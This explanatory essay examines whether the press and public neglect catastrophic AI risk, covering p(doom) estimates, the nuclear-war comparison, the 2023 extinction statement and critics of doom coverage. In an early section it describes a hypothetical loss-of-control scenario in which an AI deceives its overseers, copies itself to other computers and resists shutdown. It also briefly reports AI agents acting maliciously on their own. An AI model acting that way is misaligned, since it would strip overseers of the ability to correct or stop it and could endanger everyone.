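# Whether the public and the press ignore catastrophic AI risk

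## What is said to be ignored

Many people argue online that artificial intelligence (AI) could be as deadly as nuclear war and that almost nobody is talking about it. A reader may accept the claim about the danger without accepting the claim about how little attention it gets, or the reverse.

Journalists have also complained that AI risk gets too little attention. In CNN's media newsletter at the end of May 2023, the writer complained that news organisations had treated a warning of human extinction as "just another headline". Almost three years later, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced a podcast episode with the remark that people had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". An online list, *10 obvious reasons that the danger from AGI is way more serious*, ranks artificial general intelligence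 (AGI, roughly AI that can match a human mind in every area) as a greater danger than nuclear weapons, partly on the grounds that politicians at least take nuclear weapons seriously.

People use the terms in this debate loosely. Here, catastrophic AI risk means the chance that AI causes deaths or disruption on the scale of a major war or pandemic, or worse. Existential risk is the part of that risk in which AI kills all humans or permanently ends human control of the future. A nuclear-scale danger is one said to be as harmful as nuclear war, whether or not it involves nuclear weapons. Present harms are those AI already causes or soon will, such as bias, fraud, job loss and pollution.

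### The feared catastrophes

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts mostly worry that people will lose control of very powerful AI or turn it into a weapon.

Misuse is the use of AI by people who intend harm. Designing a pathogen or nerve agent, or crippling a country's infrastructure with a cyberattack, takes rare expertise. A capable AI system could supply much of that expertise to people who lack it, so more people could cause mass death. Dangerous requests are hard to filter out because they resemble useful ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

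People could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. In this scenario, developers build a system whose goals differ from what they intended, and it is capable enough to hide the difference. It deceives the people overseeing it, copies itself to other computers and resists attempts to switch it off. Nobody can then correct it, whatever it does. For this to happen, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, concealment and evading oversight. An Axios article cites the judgement in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that existing systems could not cause such a loss of control. The article also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

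Another fear is that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems, with each generation arriving faster than the last, until people no longer understand what they have built. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is a reason to expect little warning of the other dangers. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more reliable ways to keep it working toward their aims. In that case, he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "most people could die".

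### What p(doom) measures

AI insiders use the shorthand p(doom) for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and their estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, between 10% and 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, though *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, quotes him as putting the danger above 50% in 2024. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

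These estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Some people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control that leaves people alive. Some have the next ten years in mind, and others set no date. None of the figures is based on measurement. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

A researcher in an AI laboratory may give a 10% chance of catastrophe to express deep uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but people outside the laboratories hear it as a safety report. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

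*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people working in AI, out of 1,090 invited. It found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Only about one in ten of those invited responded, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the two opinions clearly coexist. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzed guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that people who disagreed about existential risk seldom disputed current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and today's evidence cannot settle either question.

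### How the nuclear comparison spread

Early comparisons between AI and nuclear technology were more about power and ambition than deaths. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* quotes Bill Gates, who in 2019 described the two as among the few technologies "that are both promising and dangerous". In an interview that year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared his company to the Manhattan Project.

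*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that produced chatbots. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It asked respondents whether they agreed that "It is plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause ..." that is "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The scale had no neutral point, though respondents could decline to take a side, and they were told to choose a "weak" answer even if they leaned only slightly one way.

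About 480 people completed the survey. The published results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues since 2019, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Among those who took a side, 36%, or roughly a hundred people, agreed or weakly agreed. Americans were over-represented, and respondents had most often heard of the survey through Twitter.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might honestly agree with the statement, because it uses the words "plausible" and "could". But some respondents objected to "all-out nuclear war" and said they would have accepted a milder phrase, so Michael and colleagues suspected that 36% understates serious concern about AI. Others disliked the reference to AI "decisions", because people choose the data, the design and the uses. The figure is the share of researchers who would not rule out a catastrophe,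 not the probability that one will happen.

Much of this fell away in the retelling. In their paper Michael and colleagues gave the statement a short label, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", which respondents never saw. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly digest from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the editors put that label on a chart and remarked that "only 36%" of researchers held the view. They left it out of the chapter's highlights. The press noticed it anyway:

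- At Fortune, Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, credited the result to "a new Stanford report" and wrote of researchers whom Stanford had surveyed. Futurism made the same mistake.
- At Fox News, Koberg (2023), in *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, turned an admission of plausibility into a prediction and misquoted "plausible" as "possible". Koberg did tell readers that more researchers had disagreed than agreed.
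- Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* passed on material from a software vendor, Atlas VPN, according to which more than a third of experts believe that AI "will cause" such a catastrophe.

In this case, editors made the warning stronger than the researchers had. A minority of the researchers agreed that a catastrophe was possible, and within a year editors were presenting this as an expert forecast. This is only one episode, though, and it can't replace a count of coverage.

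The best-known version of the comparison followed on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for experts and public figures to sign: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed by the day of publication. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included Gates, professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology.

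The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement aims to make it common knowledge how many experts share that concern. The statement's brevity helped to gather signatures but left much open. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, pointed out to the Science Media Centre that it has 22 words and that only the first half is about AI. The signatories had endorsed a ranking of priorities, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War".

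Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Scholars have also compared the two. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, and found that many justify the comparison by the magnitude of the possible harm.

### What the comparison leaves out

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States used two against Japanese cities in 1945. Klyman and Piliero write that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths". AI catastrophes are forecasts, so comparing them with nuclear war means comparing a judgement about the future with existing weapons and a historical record.

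Warnings of catastrophic AI risk are forecasts, but they could still be right. Physicists were also forecasting between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, and Hatz describes how Leó Szilárd tried in those years to alert policymakers to a weapon nobody had yet built. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, drew on the same period when he called for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the bomb. The late 1930s are a fairer comparison than the Cold War, but a discouraging one for those who want more attention paid to AI risk, because governments built their nuclear rules after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has produced no event that would create similar agreement about the danger.

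A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, while anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has released it. Private companies lead the work on AI, whereas governments led the work on the bomb. These differences matter much more for control than for the size of the harm, which is why *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the technologies' consequences rather than their physics. The comparison is harder to defend if AI causes harm gradually. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), likens AI disruption to nuclear winter, a slow and uncertain cascade through many systems, rather than to a sudden attack. Reporters who expect a sudden disaster could miss that kind of harm.

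The seriousness of a risk depends on how likely the harm is as well as how large, and LeCun's remark about a nuclear holocaust concerns the likelihood. Someone could accept that an AI catastrophe might kill as many people as a nuclear war, think it a hundred times less likely, and reasonably want newspapers to cover it less.

### Three meanings of "ignored"

People who say that catastrophic AI risk is ignored may mean that the press does not report it, that the public does not believe it, or that nobody acts on it. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

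Counts of news items can help show how the press reports a subject if they separate volume, which is how many items the press publishes, from prominence, which is how high editors place those items and how urgently reporters write them. Coverage of the May 2023 statement shows how the two can differ. Many articles reported the statement, including BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. CNN's writer conceded that newsrooms were covering AI, but complained that some large organisations had no article about the statement on their homepages and that the coverage lacked urgency. This complaint was about prominence, and it rested on one journalist's impression of a single day.

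Many people will agree with a frightening statement that they would not have raised themselves, so opinion polls can show belief without showing salience, which is how readily a subject comes to mind as important without prompting. In a poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in May 2023, 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. A year earlier, the Pew Research Center had published the main reasons for worry among Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI. In Stanford HAI's summary, 19% named lost jobs, 16% named surveillance, hacking and privacy, and 8% named AI growing too powerful or outsmarting people. The dates and samples differ, so the gap between 61% and 8% is only a rough guide to the difference between belief and salience.

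Action on a risk shows up in budgets, laws and company plans. Funders call a problem neglected when it receives little money and work for its size. A danger can get heavy press coverage and still be neglected in this sense, or receive steady funding while hardly anyone writes about it.

Public attention to AI catastrophe jumped in the spring of 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the extinction statement appeared about two months apart. It jumped again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 110 million views on X.

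## The view that press and public are ignoring the danger

In May 2023 CNN's media newsletter compared the calm coverage of the extinction statement with early reporting on Covid-19. Newsrooms had published stories about the virus's slow spread, but by the time their coverage conveyed how serious it was, the virus had "already effectively upended the world". If the comparison is right, reporters can report the facts about an approaching disaster and still fail to warn the public, so a large number of articles would not disprove the complaint that the danger is being ignored.

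The argument assumes the danger is real, though. The newsletter ends with Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, asking whether anyone really needs more evidence that AI's harm "could be as big as nuclear war". A reporter who was not yet persuaded would need more. The comparison with Covid is also easy to make in hindsight, because that warning came true. In February 2020 reporters had patients, deaths and infection counts to work from, whereas on AI catastrophe they had a one-sentence statement and a list of names.

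### Tegmark's asteroid

Five weeks before the statement, Max Tegmark (2023) made a broader accusation in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. Tegmark is a physicist whose Future of Life Institute had organised the open letter calling for a pause. He asked readers of Time to suppose that astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of the astronomers gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. People would presumably rush to deflect it. He then cited a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds, and described the response to that risk as "denial, mockery, and resignation".

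The title refers to a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but get less attention than celebrity gossip, lobbyists and people who deny that the asteroid exists. Tegmark rewrote common replies to warnings about AI as remarks about the asteroid. Some people believe only brains can be intelligent, so they say there is no asteroid. Others say it won't arrive for a long time, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng did in 2016 when he compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark complained that the press discusses jobs and bias but, with rare exceptions, "shies away from the elephant in the room", by which he meant superintelligence.

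Tegmark thought the subject was missing, while CNN's writer thought it was present but lacked the urgency it deserved. Both could have been right, since the extinction statement appeared between their articles.

Asteroid risk is easier to estimate than AI risk. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path, and each new observation improves the estimate. AI researchers who put the risk at 10% are reporting a judgement, and colleagues with the same evidence reach very different ones. But Tegmark's case is stronger than the asteroid comparison suggests, because people are building AI and could stop, although he doubts that any company can pause alone.

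### Why the warnings might not get through

CNN's writer suspected that people push the thought aside because they find it hard to believe a science-fiction apocalypse could happen. Tegmark, by contrast, had expected people to be readier to act on the threat because Hollywood has made blockbusters about it for years. The films may have made the idea familiar but also hard to believe.

*Facing AI extinction*, David Krueger's comment piece in New Scientist, put more weight on the history of AI research. Researchers had lived through several waves of excitement that came to nothing. By 2012 most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in reproducing human intelligence, and they worked on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the danger, researchers assumed they were ignorant. Krueger, who works in the field, knew the argument that AI systems might seek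 power and resist shutdown, but he once assumed that the experts had good reasons not to worry. After ten years among them he decided that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. His account explains why researchers kept quiet, and reporters who asked them for guidance would have picked up the same attitude.

Editors may also fear looking gullible. Krueger begins with Karine Jean-Pierre, then the White House press secretary, who could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. A reporter who sees that has a reason to avoid the subject next time. This explanation is plausible, but neither CNN's writer nor Tegmark quotes an editor who held back an article for fear of ridicule.

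Catastrophic AI risk is also hard to report because no such catastrophe has happened. Tegmark observes that people struggle to fear what they have never experienced, and that an immediate threat can keep them from noticing a greater one. Krueger notes that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone. Reporters therefore have to rely on expert opinion, and they can publish the same opinion only so many times.

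Tegmark also suspects that self-interest keeps people quiet, since companies fear regulation and researchers fear for their funding. He points to a statement by present and past presidents of the largest AI society that listed many risks but left out superintelligence. But five weeks after he wrote this, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI, so fear of regulation did not keep everyone quiet.

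All of these explanations assume that the neglect is a mistake, but an editor might hear the warning and give it little space because they find it improbable.

### The argument from expected deaths

Tegmark's comparison leads naturally to a calculation, though he did not do it himself. Expected deaths are the number of people a disaster would kill, multiplied by the probability that it happens. For a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth:

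0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000

That is roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. If editors gave out space in proportion to expected deaths, AI would take up almost all of the front page.

A columnist in The Spectator Australia drew a similar contrast with climate change, complaining that "no one seems to care" about a machine that chooses whom to kill. According to the columnist, the World Health Organization estimates that climate change will kill an extra 250,000 people a year, but climate scientists have never put the odds of human extinction by 2040 at 25%. The table compares the expected deaths from extinction with the 250,000 a year from climate change.

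| Chance of human extinction | Expected deaths | Equivalent years of climate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 billion | 8,000 |
| 10% | 800 million | 3,200 |
| 1% | 80 million | 320 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 32 |
| 0.003% | about 250,000 | about 1 |

The argument allows for a lot of doubt about Tegmark's figure. Even if the figure is a hundred times too high, the expected deaths still number 8 million. Spreading the full 10% over a century gives 8 million expected deaths a year, 32 times the climate estimate.

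Krueger gives a reason not to leave the matter to developers. He imagines a system with a 99% chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone. He says many people might choose to switch it on. Each of them would be accepting 80 million expected deaths (1% of about 8 billion people), nearly all of them other people's.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, thinks even the comparison with nuclear war is too mild. In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, he told Jim Rutt that a nuclear weapon has no goals and never tries to escape or make itself more explosive. AI much smarter than people could have goals of its own and invent stronger weapons to reach them. Soares thinks extinction is almost certain if developers carry on,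 which would put expected deaths close to 8 billion.

The weak part of the calculation is the probability of extinction, which nobody has measured. The world's population is known, so the whole dispute is about that probability. In the survey Tegmark cited, half of the respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance. In a survey from the same year by Michael and colleagues, only 36% of those who took a side called a smaller, nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible.

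With 8 billion lives at stake, even a tiny probability is enough to outrank real events. If someone asserts a one-in-a-million chance that a new technology will kill everyone, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, more than any plane crash has caused. An editor who followed the rule would have to make room for anybody with a frightening enough story. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024), a reply to Tegmark and his fellow campaigners, objects in its subtitle that people can imagine terrible events that never happen. An editor therefore needs separate evidence for the probability before using the multiplication, though the objection doesn't show that 10% is wrong.

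Editors don't allocate coverage by expected deaths for other subjects either. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year and rarely leads the news, while a single air crash can lead it for days. Reporters look for events, and a risk that barely changes from day to day gives them little to report. The film Tegmark chose was meant as a satire about climate change, whose campaigners have the same grievance. Expected deaths may be a good reason for the press to give more coverage to AI catastrophe and other slow or uncertain killers, but they aren't evidence that editors treat AI worse than other risks.

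More coverage would also have to do some good. A small effect would be enough, because lowering the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. But readers do not always draw the intended conclusion from a warning. A writer at Hot Air (2026), a conservative American site, quoted a warning that advanced AI could be the gravest security threat in a century, and concluded that the real worry was letting China build it first.

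### Shumer's essay and its critics

That warning reached Hot Air through the most widely seen complaint of this kind, a post mainly about work that Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published on X on 10 February 2026. Fortune ran a shortened version the next day. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) told readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in a strange corner of the internet. About three weeks later the world had changed. He wrote that people were now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

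His evidence came from his own job, where he would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished software. He said lawyers, accountants and others who work at a screen would soon have the same experience, within one to five years according to the people building the systems. He thought most people had missed this because they had tried an early or free chatbot and given up. He also blamed insiders for giving their friends a polite "cocktail-party version" of what they knew.

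Shumer said in *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) that he wrote the essay for his parents because the existing articles were "written for nerds by nerds". Abram Brown agreed in *AI Industry's Big Flaw* that nobody in the industry spoke plainly, and he read the essay as a call to adopt AI more urgently. Shumer also argued in *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* that even at a 20% chance, people would deserve to know and to have time to prepare.

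He recommended preparing by paying for the best chatbot, practising with it for an hour a day and building up savings, none of which would help against extinction. The full post did turn to larger dangers near the end, with a thought experiment that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published in January. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in about 2027. Amodei wrote that a competent security official would probably call it the most serious threat in a century. Fortune's shorter version of the post left this passage out.

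Critics responded to Shumer within days, mostly about jobs. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, thought Shumer might be right about the direction of change but called the tone fearmongering. Kahn argued that developers can test automatically whether a program works, but nobody has an equivalent test for a legal argument or a treatment plan. Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype". Shumer had cited a benchmark that tracks how long a task AI can complete, without mentioning that it required success only half the time. Parmy Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, found no hard data in the essay's 4,783 words to suggest that AI would soon put millions of professionals out of work. These objections concern the AI systems of early 2026 and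 the speed of automation, so they don't address whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

Pedro Pavón criticised the Covid comparison in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, writing that Covid was fast and biological and "didn't need a 5,000-word essay to convince you it was real". He argued that AI has to pass through markets, regulation and company purchasing. But Shumer's point was that plenty of people did need convincing in February 2020. Slow company purchasing might protect an accountant's job for some years, but it would do little to stop someone using AI to design a pathogen.

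Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt*, objected that Matt Shumer's essay was bound to frighten people because it opened with a pandemic that killed millions. They added that the panic of the Covid years was a poor response even to a pandemic. Quillette's *Keep Calm and Adapt* (2026) placed Shumer in a long history of fear about new technology.

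An editor worried about looking credulous could learn from what happened with Shumer's essay at Fortune. According to om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), the magazine's editor-in-chief welcomed the essay enthusiastically, and a day later Kahn, its own AI editor, attacked it. In 2024 Shumer had also promoted an AI model as the best open-source model in the world, then apologised after independent researchers could not reproduce his results.

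### Soares and the lull

Six weeks after Shumer's post, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy released a podcast episode with Soares about why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse. The introduction describes how, at the time of the open letter, legislators drafted bills to restrain the most powerful models and famous scientists travelled the world giving warnings. Then people began using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties, and "we moved on". The programme's own explanation is that the technology had become too ordinary to frighten people, whereas the writer of CNN's newsletter thought the danger was too strange for people to take in.

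Any lull in attention was relative to 2023, and Soares himself had an audience. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and NPR reported on it that September in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Michigan Public, 2025). Rutt told Soares that everybody was talking about the book, but Rutt had signed the extinction statement and followed the subject since 2009, so the people around him were probably not typical.

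The claim that people had stopped talking about the end of the world is surprising, because tens of millions had seen Shumer's warning shortly before. But Shumer's critics were arguing about employment. Kahn, Marcus and Olson all answered him at length without discussing Amodei's "country of geniuses". Tegmark had noticed the same habit three years earlier, writing that most people who took advanced AI seriously talked about every risk except superintelligence.

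### How a post with 80 million views can call its subject ignored

Shumer closed by asking readers to share the essay, because "Most people won't hear it until it's too late." Creative Collaboration's *The AI industry has a big Chicken Little problem* (2026) reported that the essay had 42 million views on 11 February. By the next morning it had 73 million, and a week later Olson reported more than 80 million.

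Even if each of the 80 million views came from a different person, that would be about 1% of the world's population, so Shumer was literally right that most people would not hear him. A view also doesn't mean the person read all 5,000 words, and his interviewer described X's figures as "not-always-reliable". Attention was large but brief, with most of the views coming in the first two days.

Saying that people are ignoring the danger also helps a post spread. Readers who believe their friends haven't heard the news have a reason to share it, as Shumer told his: "You can be the reason someone you care about gets a head start." Readers therefore tend to see the complaints of neglect that spread widely, since a warning that everyone ignored would never have reached them.

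The press did not ignore Shumer's essay. Fortune alone published it and two long replies in ten days. "Ignored" better describes the risk of extinction, because people can talk about AI constantly without saying much about its deadliest risks. In December 2025 a Radiolab host called AI something that "everybody is talking about, but nobody seems to actually understand" (Radiolab, 2025).

Shumer mostly meant that people were not acting. He wrote that most people at most companies were "still ignoring this", and that almost nobody was spending an hour a day experimenting with AI. Tegmark also wanted action. He wanted a pause in training the most powerful models, and noted that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had agreed to one. In this sense, the claim that people are ignoring the danger can be true even if many of them have read Shumer's post and agree with all of it.

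## The view that AI doom gets too much coverage

Many critics think the press already gives AI doom too much space. Some say the coverage draws attention away from harms AI is causing now or advertises the companies' products, and others blame reporters for repeating warnings without asking who is behind them. One critic can make several of these complaints. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who suspected that the extinction statement of May 2023 was a media stunt. She thought it made the technology look more powerful than it was and took attention away from "the actual harms being done, now".

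The complaints need different evidence, though, and the people who make them often disagree. Evidence that a warning is self-serving wouldn't show that it is false, for example, and sincere warnings could still distract readers.

### Distraction from present harms

When Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, he told CNN that the concerns of earlier critics inside the company were less existentially serious than the danger of machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, objected in Fast Company. She said AI's present harms fall hardest on women, black and disabled people, and workers in insecure jobs, and are existential for them.

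In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, and that this competition attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the debate while other communities have little say.

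Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems, attended a closed Senate forum that September with Musk and Gates. A few weeks later, she argued in The Atlantic that what AI does now matters more than what people imagine it might do. She was worried about systems that do harm because they work badly, rather than the highly capable ones described in extinction warnings.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument in most detail in the magazine Noema in July 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the other three are academics in Montreal. They accept that most people who raise the alarm are sincere, but think they have overlooked the side effects. Their reasoning has five steps:

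1. Institutions can do only so much at once. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study a limited number of risks, and funders have to choose.
2. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to gather around one subject.
3. Extinction is so terrible in theory that it can outrank every other harm, even if it is very unlikely.
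4. Regulators and researchers with extinction in mind design their rules and studies around imagined future systems.
5. Harms that already exist, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and cyberattacks, therefore get less money, research and law.

Their example for the fourth step is open-source models, which anyone can download. Limiting the release of these models makes sense if the aim is to stop an AI system escaping human control. But the same limits could make AI harder to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent.

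The argument describes crowding out, in which one concern loses attention or money because another gains it. That happens only if the total stays roughly fixed. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 10 of them about extinction. A wave of warnings then raises the total to 200, with 80 about extinction. The share of articles about other harms falls from 90% to 60%, but their number rises from 90 to 120. These figures are invented, and only experiments and counts of real coverage can show what happens in practice. A legislature's time is closer to fixed, although one bill can deal with several harms.

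Richards and colleagues also write that giving priority to extinction may hurt work on known harms, but "The converse is not true." Limited attention alone can't explain this difference, because time spent on bias also takes time away from work on extinction. They explain the difference by arguing that AI could kill everyone only after passing several checkpoints that people can watch. For example, it would need automated mines, power plants and chip factories to survive without humans, or control of weapons of mass destruction. Keeping AI out of nuclear command and teaching people to resist manipulation would therefore reduce both near and remote dangers.

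Addressing present harms would also reduce catastrophic risk in some cases but not others. Making facial recognition fairer, for example, would do nothing to stop an AI system from copying itself to other computers. Somebody also has to watch the checkpoints, and people who never hear about the remote danger have little reason to do so.

Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so terrible that people should believe in God however unlikely it seems. If a harm is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, which outweighs any finite harm. But the expected-deaths calculation uses a finite number of lives, so the number of expected deaths is small if the probability is low enough.

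Richards and colleagues argue against urgency by comparing AI risk to an asteroid strike. They say governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable, and put the money into problems such as clean energy instead. Tegmark also compared AI to an asteroid, but he was arguing for urgency and gave his asteroid a 10% chance of killing everyone. The two comparisons differ mainly in the odds.

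They also ask why researchers don't stop if they find extinction plausible, and infer that most researchers don't really believe it is. Krueger's example of a machine with a 1% chance of killing everyone suggests that researchers may instead carry on because they would enjoy the rewards themselves while everyone shared the danger.

Richards and colleagues still think AI could kill millions of people, for instance if a military gave it control of nuclear weapons. They think a flawed system is more likely to cause such a catastrophe than a superintelligent one, and they object to treating the risk of extinction from superintelligence as a global priority.

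The complaint returned in September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and Musk joined calls to slow down AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Natasha Lennard (2026) wrote that, whatever the CEOs believe, warning of extinction gives them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage AI already does. She also found the timing suspicious, because people of different political views were uniting against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

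The timing can just as easily count against Lennard's argument. Extinction warnings had been circulating widely since the spring of 2023, and opposition to data centres grew anyway. Perhaps it would have grown faster without the warnings, but she offers no evidence of that.

People can also object to both kinds of danger together. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published by the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, treated extinction as one of many catastrophic harms and asked why anyone gives "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future. Someone who already resents a company's data centre has one more reason to oppose the company after hearing that its product might kill everyone. *Discipline and Punish* (2026), published by Truthdig, also on the left, warned instead that the companies use the threat of apocalypse to misdirect their opponents.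 Even Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue AI can interest policymakers in AI safety, although they fear it will backfire.

### Warnings as advertising

In the resignation post that set off the September 2026 coverage, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Michael Serazio (2026) replied in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, that a warning can be real and still help to sell the product.

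Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks warnings that AI could end humanity make the technology seem more powerful to investors and customers, "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. To justify such prices, they need investors to believe they have the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end humanity sounds that powerful. Customers may similarly conclude that AI capable of destroying civilisation can handle everyday tasks such as answering emails.

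Richard Seymour put the argument more bluntly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He wrote that the insiders' real message is that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Critics had also made the point in 2023. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who said that making people fear your work is a good way to convince them it is powerful. They also mention a New York Times profile of Anthropic, published the day the company launched a new chatbot, that described employees' dread of catastrophe and the company's method for making chatbots behave better.

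Serazio's own research fits the theory badly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies sell convenience when they address customers directly, with advertisements in which AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters. They might save the fear for investors, but evidence of that would have to come from investors. The AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded, describes claims that artificial general intelligence is months or weeks away as central to the companies' pitch for money, but a company can make such claims without mentioning extinction.

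Jacobin said that the warnings hadn't hurt business, while Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of them. Neither observation is strong evidence of how the warnings affected business, because investment could have grown in spite of them and share prices fall for many reasons.

If fear helped sell AI, more of the people selling it would presumably encourage that fear, but several have played it down. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train AI, so he gains as much as anyone when people believe AI is powerful. Yet he told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and in 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

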